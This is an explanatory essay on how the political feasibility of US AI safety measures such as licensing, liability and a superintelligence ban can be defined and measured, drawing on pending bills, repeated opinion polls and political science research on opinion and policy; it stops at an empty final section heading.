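# How the political feasibility of AI safety measures changes over time, and how to measure it

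## What does it mean for an AI policy to be politically feasible?

In 2023 two US senators proposed licensing for advanced AI, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing certain models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly favoured the idea that year. By 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had rejected it, and in December 2026 another senator put licensing into a bill.

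The question of whether licensing was politically realistic would have had a different answer in each of those three years. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had written the proposal with the Republican Josh Hawley, told a Senate hearing that he hoped to see licensing rules pass within months (*Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*). They did not pass, and the mood in Washington turned against regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government went on to oppose even the states' attempts to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

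Political feasibility is the probability that a government adopts a measure and keeps it, within a stated period, in a stated place, given a stated effort by its supporters. People who call a policy "unrealistic" usually leave out at least two of the four details this definition requires: the measure, the place, the period, and the amount of effort.

Political feasibility has to be judged for a particular measure, because legislators vote on specific texts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is licensing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety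 standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Because the proposals differ, a 40 percent estimate that Congress will "regulate frontier AI" doesn't give the chance that it will require licensing.

Who can block an AI policy depends on where it would apply. A licensing rule needs approval from the state legislature and the governor to apply in California, and from Congress and the president to apply nationwide.

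"By when" involves two dates, the deadline and the day on which someone makes the estimate. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, about a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The Act's chance of becoming law before then is close to nil. Its chance by the end of 2028 may be higher, because the Democrats retake Congress in the new year (Broadband Breakfast, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). With a fixed deadline, the chance tends to shrink as time runs out, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Comparisons across time therefore need a period of fixed length, such as "within two years of asking".

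Effort matters because the same outcome takes some people more effort than others. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) uses the example of health care reform, where a senator who wants a bill to pass only has to vote for it, while outside campaigners must spend money and time persuading voters and politicians. A 5 percent chance of passing means something very different for a policy backed by three volunteers than for one backed by a hundred-million-dollar campaign.

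### Ruled out, or merely unlikely

Philosophers have studied the same concept. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and derives a categorical and a comparative test from it. Silva restates and defends this account.

An outcome is feasible in the binary sense if, at the time in question, some agent (a person or an organised group such as a state) could do something that would bring it about. Only hard constraints, namely logic, the content of the concepts involved and the laws of nature, can rule out an outcome in this sense. Scalar feasibility comes in degrees and concerns how likely the outcome is. It also depends on soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives.

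Nearly every AI measure under debate passes the binary test. Congress could require licences, for example, without violating any law of logic or physics. A statute passed in 2026 cannot secure government approval before the release of a model that came out in 2023, and no statute can both override every state AI law and leave the stronger ones in force, but drafters can easily avoid such impossibilities. So a commentator who says that licensing "isn't feasible" is almost always talking about soft constraints, and on this account people can overcome any soft constraint. Even a binary verdict can change with time. A person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today but may be able to after some years of study. Soft constraints can loosen over decades or, after a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as an accident), within weeks.

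The political theorist David Wiens has objected that the means of loosening constraints are also limited. Money, time and motivation used for one cause can't be used for another, so two goals can each be attainable alone but not together. Silva answers that an assessment should consider one outcome and one agent at a time, and leave the choice among combinations to a later step. That is a fair answer about what "feasible" means, but Wiens's point still matters for a campaign with a fixed budget. If its chance of winning licensing and its chance of winning a liability law each depend on using all its staff, it can't have both chances at once.

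Silva holds that a senator's fear of losing the next election has no bearing on what is feasible *for that senator*, who can vote yes and accept the consequences. But forecasters have to count that fear, because to everyone else it is another person's motive, and so a soft constraint that lowers the odds. The Overton window, the best-known idea about how political possibility changes, describes that one constraint.

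### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can back at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to answer prospective donors. They wondered why they should give money to an institute with no power to change anything when they could give it to politicians, who pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center, Overton replied that politicians cannot pass whatever they like, because their sense of what is popular limits them to a narrow set of ideas.

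Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, explains that the possible policies on one subject can be arranged along a line from more free to less free, or from less government intervention to more. Overton drew the line vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. For schooling, one end is no government involvement, and the other is a rule that every child must attend a federally controlled school. The window is the range of neighbouring policies on the line that are acceptable at a given time, and it can slide, widen or narrow.

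On this account, politicians mostly follow social change. Lehman calls the politician who moves the window "a rare and special case"; usually social change comes first, then political change, then policy. Drink-driving laws fit this pattern. The Mackinac Center points out that advocates needed decades to change them, and that all 50 states now have tough penalties. Prohibition also shows how policy depends on social support, because the movement behind it was strong enough to win a national ban on alcohol but too weak to sustain it. This is a good reason to include the words "and keeps it" in the definition of feasibility.

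As a description of why legislators shy away from some ideas, this is plausible. As a measuring tool it fails in several ways.

Some AI policies don't fit on a single scale of freedom that runs from no rules, through voluntary testing and licensing, to a ban. Liability leaves a developer free to release anything but makes it pay for the harm afterwards, and it is hard to say whether that is more or less free than a licence. Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, moves power from the states to the federal government and has no natural place on the scale. Yet preemption is central to fights over bills. When Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft AI bill in June 2026, ArcaMax reported that its three-year preemption of state laws on AI development had already brought Trahan significant pushback. None of the three December proposals preempts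 stronger state laws. The scale also predicts support poorly. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

The Overton window has no unit of measurement. Observers can say that it moved but not how far or how fast, so they cannot compare its movement in 2023 with its movement in 2026. Its edges are also hard to observe separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain. The Mackinac Center places the two extreme schooling policies outside the window because virtually no politician endorses them, and then explains politicians' reluctance by where the window lies. Avoiding this circularity requires independent evidence of where the edges are, such as polls.

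The window's most serious problem for anyone planning a campaign is that it doesn't distinguish between what politicians can say and what they can enact. The Center's own pages refer variously to policies that politicians can "support", "espouse", "put in place" and "pass". Politicians can often do one of these without another. Lehman wrote in November 2009 that key members of Congress were reluctant to back a massive federal health care bill because a vote outside the window would expose them to voters' anger. Congress still passed the Affordable Care Act four months later, and voters punished the Democrats by ending their House majority that autumn. More commonly, a politician campaigns on an idea for years and keeps winning elections, but never gets a vote on it.

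### Six stages, and where a bill can die

We can distinguish talk about a policy from its enactment by recording which observable stage of adoption it has reached. The stages, in order, are discussion, proposal by an officeholder, drafting as a bill, passage by a chamber, enactment, and enforcement.

For example, researchers and campaigners had for years discussed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. On 23 September 2026, lawmakers unveiled legislation for a permanent ban and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The House bill, H.R. 10538, would require permits for work on "advanced" AI, a threshold that the department could adjust, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would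 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Wilkins adds that the support of more moderate Democrats remains in doubt. In early December 2026, the ban is therefore at the stage "drafted as a bill".

In 2023, licensing had reached only the "proposed by an officeholder" rung of the ladder. In September 2025, a few months after Altman changed his mind about licensing, Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill that would make developers of advanced AI go through a federal safety evaluation before their systems entered commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The ladder makes the puzzle about licensing less strange by showing that the legislative text advanced while industry support fell.

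Proposals at the same stage can differ in how likely they are to be adopted. The superintelligence ban and the MONITOR Act are at the same stage, but few people would give them the same odds. The difference is in how likely each is to get through the remaining stages.

A US bill becomes law in a fixed sequence. A member introduces it, and the chamber refers it to a committee; the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still has a blank for the committee's name. The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills end there without a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the full chamber takes it up. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely, which is called a filibuster, and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to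 stop them. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

A veto point is any place where one person or body can stop the measure, and supporters have to get past all of them. Suppose a bill has a 70 percent chance at each of six points: committee and floor in the House, committee and floor in the Senate, agreement on a common text, and the president. Its chance of enactment is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent. These figures are invented, but a measure with good odds at every step can have poor odds overall. An election can change who controls some of these points. In January 2027 new people take over the committees and the floor schedule, while the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto remain.

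After a law is enacted, agencies still have to write rules and apply them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Six indicators bear on feasibility, and each of them covers only part of the ladder.

| Indicator | Stage it speaks to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Discussed | How much voters care, and whether any legislator will act |
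| Open letters | Discussed, sometimes proposed or drafted | The views of people who hold votes in Congress |
| Bills | Proposed, drafted | Whether leaders will ever schedule a vote |
| Votes | Passed by a chamber, enacted | Everything that never reaches the floor |
| Executive acts | Enforced, sometimes with no new statute | Whether the next president will keep them |
| Forecasts | Whichever stage the question names | The effort that supporters will make |

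Bills are easy to count, but introducing one is weak evidence that it will pass. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI measures across both chambers by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Cosponsors from the other party or a committee vote are stronger evidence. Letters are weaker evidence than introductions, though legislation occasionally responds to one. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, a statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

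Executive acts can skip the middle of the ladder. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. Someone who followed only bills would have placed licensing at "drafted" and missed that the government was already doing something close to it, though a later president could withdraw it.

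Forecasts are the only indicator on the list that comes as a probability. A good forecasting question specifies the measure, the place and the deadline, but almost never how hard supporters will push. A forecast of 10 percent therefore already includes the forecaster's guess about that effort, and a campaign that wants to know how much its own work would add has to estimate that separately.

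## What do repeated polls show about public demand for limits on AI?

A poll can show that opinion has changed only if the pollster has asked the same kind of sample the same question before, with the same answer options. Comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys cover only one point in time, according to Our World in Data, a research website that publishes long-run trends.

Polls on whether AI is developing too fast show how easily other comparisons mislead. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent said "too fast" in a 2023 survey by the nonprofit Sentience Institute. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said so in late September 2026, when the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Together,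 the two figures appear to show a 15-point rise in three years.

But polls taken in 2026 alone differ by more than that. A Pew Research Center survey in February found 63 percent (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 percent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a poll of 1,502 registered voters, reported about a week before AP-NORC began its interviews, only half said so (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Opinion is unlikely to have risen 8 points, fallen 21 and risen 14 within seven months.

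Part of the difference comes from the answer options. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 19 percent were uncertain, while 99 percent of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three substantive answers. About 60 percent of the people who gave a definite answer in 2023 said "too fast", and most of the apparent 15-point rise disappears when that figure is used. AP-NORC's 64 percent (with a margin of error of 2.9 points) can't show a trend until AP-NORC repeats its question.

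### One jump, then three flat years

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked nearly the same question six times since 2021: whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
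| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew began the question with a short explanation of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the first result isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. The wording is the same in every poll from December 2022 on.

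Some of the movement in the table is due to chance, because a random sample differs a little from the population. In June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, the margin of error was 1.8 points, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within 1.8 points of what Pew would get by asking every adult. In June 2025, with 5,023 adults, the margin was 1.6 points, according to Mahoning Matters.

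A change between two surveys contains the luck of both. The two errors sometimes cancel, so the margin for the change is less than their sum. For independent samples it is the square root of the summed squares, √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points. The rise from 50 to 52 percent is smaller than that, so it may be nothing. (Rounding blurs it further, since the true gap between the two results could be anything from 1 to 3 points.)

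Chance, however, is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise from December 2022 to the summer of 2023. For it to do so, each survey would have needed a margin of error of almost 10 points, which is what a random sample of about 100 people gives, but Pew surveys thousands.

ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so the rise took place in the months when most people first heard of it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in Switzerland, based on the same questionnaire given to 1,514 residents in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" for making various decisions rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving the decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites Ipsos surveys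 in 30 countries, and in many of them the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks went up between 2022 and 2025.

Concern among Americans in Pew's polls then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for almost three years. In that time OpenAI dropped its support for licensing, Washington turned against regulation, and legislators moved towards the bills of late 2026. Because concern hardly changed, it can't explain why the prospects of proposals to limit AI fell and then rose again, and a forecast for licensing based on Pew's series would have been the same every year.

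Pew's question has two weaknesses as a measure of demand for limits. It covers how people feel about AI in daily life, not what they want the government to do. It also can't show whether concern is getting stronger, because a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times.

### Age and party

The overall level of concern stayed flat because large changes in two age groups nearly cancelled out. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. It barely changed among those aged 30 to 49 (48 to 51 percent) and those 65 and over (61 to 59 percent). Age groups are smaller than the full sample, so their margins of error are wider. A group of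 500 has a margin of about 4.4 points before weighting, and a change between two such groups has to exceed roughly 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The rise among adults under 30 and the fall among those aged 50 to 64 are both about twice that.

Other pollsters disagree about whether the young are especially worried. Like Pew, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that concern had risen among the young. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, above the national figure. But AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a survey taken less than two weeks before Pew's, found concern among 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73 percent of those 65 and over. Fox News likewise found that 69 percent of voters under 30 thought it urgent for the government to address AI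 regulation, compared with 84 percent of those over 65. This may be because Pew and Gallup survey all adults, while the other two survey voters, and young people who vote may be less worried about AI than those who don't. If so, legislators worried about the next election have less reason to respond to the rise among the young than Pew's numbers suggest.

The parties have moved in opposite directions too. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that concern among Republicans fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent. Among Democrats it rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.)

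Confidence in the government changed even more. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Gottfried's team at Pew found, the figures were 61 and 74 percent. The national total rose only from 62 to 67 percent, while the gap between the parties swung by 29 points. A Republican president had replaced a Democratic one in between, and many people were probably judging the president. Support for "government regulation" in the abstract therefore depends partly on who is in government, and may shift when the next president takes office in January 2029, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

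The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was the same in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found the parties only 5 points apart on mandatory safety standards. Unlike a question about a future rule, Annenberg's question invites respondents to judge the administration's record. Majorities of both parties favoured the restrictive answer on all three questions.

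### Series that disagree with Pew

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Chance could produce swings that large only if each survey's effective sample were under about 300 people, and national samples are normally much larger. So the 2025 dip in Gallup's data is real, although Pew's data show no such dip.

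Concern about extinction also dips in YouGov's polls. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. That November, the figure was 43 percent in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It was 36 percent around the end of November 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, then 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), where the series ends. YouGov later got 41 percent for a similar question, described in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, but that result doesn't extend the series because the question asked about "a technology" ending humanity and didn't mention AI.

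YouGov also found that the share of respondents who expect AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 13-point rise is well outside sampling error. Pew's figure moved from 51 to 50 percent between August 2024 and June 2025.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated a set of questions it had asked in April 2025. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The "more good" share fell by 4 points and the share with no answer fell by 7, so most of the net increase corresponds to a fall in the number of undecided people. Quinnipiac doesn't offer an "equally both" option, which may be one reason its results change more than Pew's.

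| Pollster | Question | Readings | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) | Probability panel; 3,488 adults in 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | US adults |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr), 47% (June) | Opt-in panel; 1,112 adult citizens in June 2025 |
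| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026) | US adults |
| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (Apr 2025), 74% (Mar 2026) | US adults |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) | Probability panel; 1,330 and 1,320 adults |

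Pew and Gallup both found Americans about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, but they disagree about the years in between. This matters for the history of licensing. If Gallup is right, public worry eased at about the time Washington turned against regulation and rose again before the bills of late 2026, so opinion may have had more to do with the reversals than Pew's flat line implies. Three readings can't settle the matter, and a 9-point dip is small compared with the change in Washington, but it is a reason not to treat public opinion as constant.

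Only the last two rows of the table measure demand for regulation directly. In both, demand starts high and rises slightly. Annenberg's 2.5-point rise is within the margin of error for the change, and Quinnipiac's 5-point rise is at the edge of it if each Quinnipiac poll had a margin of 3 to 4 points.

Beliefs about jobs have changed more clearly. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73 to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026 in Gallup's, and from 56 to 70 percent between the two Quinnipiac polls. The exception is YouGov (2026), which found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when the share was 63 percent.

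The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey is one of the few with questions on bans. It ran in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, and its summary, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, reports the same growth in worry that Pew found. In 2023, 63 percent of respondents said they supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, three years before anyone in Congress drafted one.

### Wording and alternatives

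In September 2026 Data for Progress, a polling firm, surveyed over 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. The report does not mention the question including a counterargument or a rival policy.

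Adding a counterargument to a poll question may not change support much. In April 2023 YouGov split 1,000 people at random into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent with a bare question, 61 percent when the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause and their fears, and 60 percent when it also included critics' warning that the proposal threatened "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov fairly concluded that wording had little effect, but with about 330 people per group the experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 7 or 8 points.

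Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the second version of the question, and 69 percent supported a pause. In the later poll, the same wording got 61 percent support. The first poll came soon after the leaders' letter, covered all adults instead of adult citizens, and asked different questions before this one. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Public support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but lost to mandatory safety and security standards by 66 to 21 percent. Yet 82 percent of these voters also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The two questions differ in what they would stop,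 but many people who endorse a halt would probably settle for rules. Support for a ban on local data centres likewise fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules.

In Congress, a ban competes with proposals like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, not with doing nothing. The 21 percent figure is therefore a better guide than the 68 percent figure to how a ban would fare against those bills. However, a member voting yes or no on a single bill faces a choice more like the one in the Data for Progress question.

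Opponents of a pause most often cite competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. They did not have to say whether they would still want a pause if China kept developing AI.

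Researchers can make people weigh safety against other goals by having them choose between whole policy packages. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent. The preference for safety was strong in the United States and did not vary with people's position on the left–right scale. The margin was much narrower than in polls where respondents give up nothing for safety.

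### Samples and sponsors

Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg use probability panels. Pew, for instance, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. A margin of error has a clear meaning for such a sample. Weighting, which corrects for over- or under-represented groups, makes the margin larger. A simple random sample of 1,320 people, the size of Annenberg's sample, would have a margin of 2.7 points, but Annenberg's published margin is 3.5.

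YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use opt-in samples of people who volunteer to take web surveys. The pollsters select and weight respondents to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. The AI Policy Institute also gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. These corrections can work well, but people who sign up for web surveys may still differ from everyone else in their views of AI, for example because they spend more time online. The institute's stated margin of 4.2 points covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for any such difference. An opt-in series can still show change if this difference stays about the same from one poll to the next.

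Some of the organisations behind these polls have political commitments. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that it educates policymakers and the public about an urgent need for AI oversight, and it has a sister organisation for advocacy. A new group founded by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had targeted, commissioned the poll that Gold reported. Data for Progress is a progressive firm.

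The advocates' results aren't obviously inflated. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, against 52 percent in Pew's survey the same month. The Bores poll had the lowest "too fast" figure of 2026, and AI came last among the 13 issues its respondents said they cared about. Advocates are more likely to exert influence by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute published the 21 percent support for a ban in a report that argues for standards, while an organisation campaigning for a ban could have led with the 63 percent figure.

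Quinnipiac and Annenberg both found that most Americans want more regulation of AI, so that finding doesn't depend on polls by advocates. Support for particular measures is less certain, because none of the repeated series above includes a question on licensing or liability.

### How firmly people hold these views

A majority is less useful to a campaign if its members would answer differently next month. In 2026, 1,241 people took both of Annenberg's surveys, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to others, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation for how often people used AI was 0.66, so views on AI's impact were about as steady as people's reports of their own behaviour. Answers about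 impact were still far from fixed, though two surveys can't separate real changes of mind from careless answers. Annenberg gives no such figure for its question on regulation.

Arguments can move people who are new to the subject. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 people with little prior exposure to the arguments raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, Soares was both speaker and researcher, and the second survey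 came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

Annenberg found one large change of opinion in the general population between its two surveys. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Among people who took both surveys, it rose by 12.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 16. The share of the same people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Annenberg's method can therefore detect a rapid shift, and in the first half of 2026 opinion shifted much more on local data centres than on federal rules for AI.

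## Why has majority support not produced federal law?

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but as of early December 2026 the United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. In surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, reported in Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), large majorities of both parties also favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

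The gap is surprising only if popular measures usually become law. Political scientists have checked, and about half the time or more they don't.

### How often majorities get what they want

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined whether policy moves when opinion does. They found 357 cases in which opinion on a policy shifted significantly between repeated questions in US surveys from 1935 to 1979, then checked how policy had changed by one year after the second survey. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases, in the opposite direction in 22 percent, and not at all in 33 percent. When policy moved, it therefore moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large or the issue was salient, meaning important to people relative to other issues.

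Some of the agreement between public opinion and policy may come from politicians persuading the public. Pollsters also tend to repeat questions about issues already on the agenda, where governments are more likely to act. Even so, a third of the shifts in opinion led to no change in policy. The 2023 jump in concern about AI would belong in that group, though Pew asked how people felt about AI, not whether they supported a policy.

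Policy can also move towards public opinion and still be far from it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) compared majority opinion with the law on 39 policies in all 50 states. They estimated opinion in each state with a model that combines national polls and census data. States where a policy had more support were more likely to have it, but law matched the majority view only 48 percent of the time. It matched more often on salient issues.

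*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the best-known federal study, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. It counted a proposal as successful if the government adopted it within four years. Proposals with narrow majority support succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and those with 80 percent support about 43 percent. Given those rates, it is not unusual that three years of popular AI proposals have produced no federal law.

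Gilens and Page are famous for a more controversial finding, that the views of people with middle incomes had close to zero effect on whether a policy was adopted, after controlling for the views of people at the 90th percentile of income and the positions of major interest groups. Affluent people's views and interest groups' positions both had substantial effects.

Critics reply that the model can hardly separate the influence of the two income groups, because they usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the middle and the rich were on the same side in about 90 percent of cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, also argues that ordinary people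 can be well represented even if the statistics show no separate influence for them. Gilens and Page answer that getting what you want because richer people also want it isn't influence. The 30 and 43 percent success rates don't depend on this dispute, so a forecaster doesn't need to resolve it.

These success rates are for changes to policy. Majorities that want to keep things as they are do better, because every veto point works in their favour. For example, Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders twice failed to get preemption of state AI laws into must-pass bills. Toscano and Stone's organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against preemption and found voters opposed to it by about 3 to 1. Public opinion doesn't fully explain those defeats, but opponents of preemption only had to block it at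 one stage each time, while supporters of a licensing law have to win at every stage.

### The public as a thermostat

Even a government that responds to public opinion may never satisfy it, and its response changes that opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model is R = P* − P, where R is the public's demand for more policy, P* is the amount people want, and P is the amount they have. If P rises while P* stays the same, R falls.

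Wlezien tested this on American spending, using surveys that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. Demand for more defence spending fell after defence budgets rose, and demand for social spending followed the same pattern. In 1980 a majority of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence, but far fewer thought so a few years into a large military build-up.

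The Annenberg Public Policy Center question on AI regulation takes the same form. In February and March 2026, 65 percent of adults answered "too little", 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". With no major federal law in place, the thermostat model predicts that "too little" will stay high, and it was slightly higher that summer. This is weak support for the model because many other theories predict the same. President Trump's June order on voluntary reviews of new AI models was a small increase in P, and demand did not visibly drop afterward. But the model only predicts a drop if the public notices what the government does, and few people may have heard of the order.

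If Congress passes an AI law, the share of respondents saying there is "too little" regulation should fall, even if nobody becomes less worried about AI. A weak law could cause a large fall, because the survey doesn't distinguish people who want slightly more regulation from people who want much more. Suppose 65 percent want more regulation, and 30 of those 65 points are people who would settle for published safety plans. A law requiring such plans would leave only 35 percent wanting more, so supporters of licensing would no longer have a majority in favor of further regulation.

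AI differs from defence spending in that the technology keeps changing. More capable models, or more lost jobs, could raise P* as quickly as Congress raises P, which would keep demand high after a law passes. Party loyalty also affects how people judge current policy. In the same Annenberg survey, 39 percent of Republicans but only 14 percent of Democrats said the government was doing about the right amount, although both live under the same federal policy.

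### A popular cause that decides few votes

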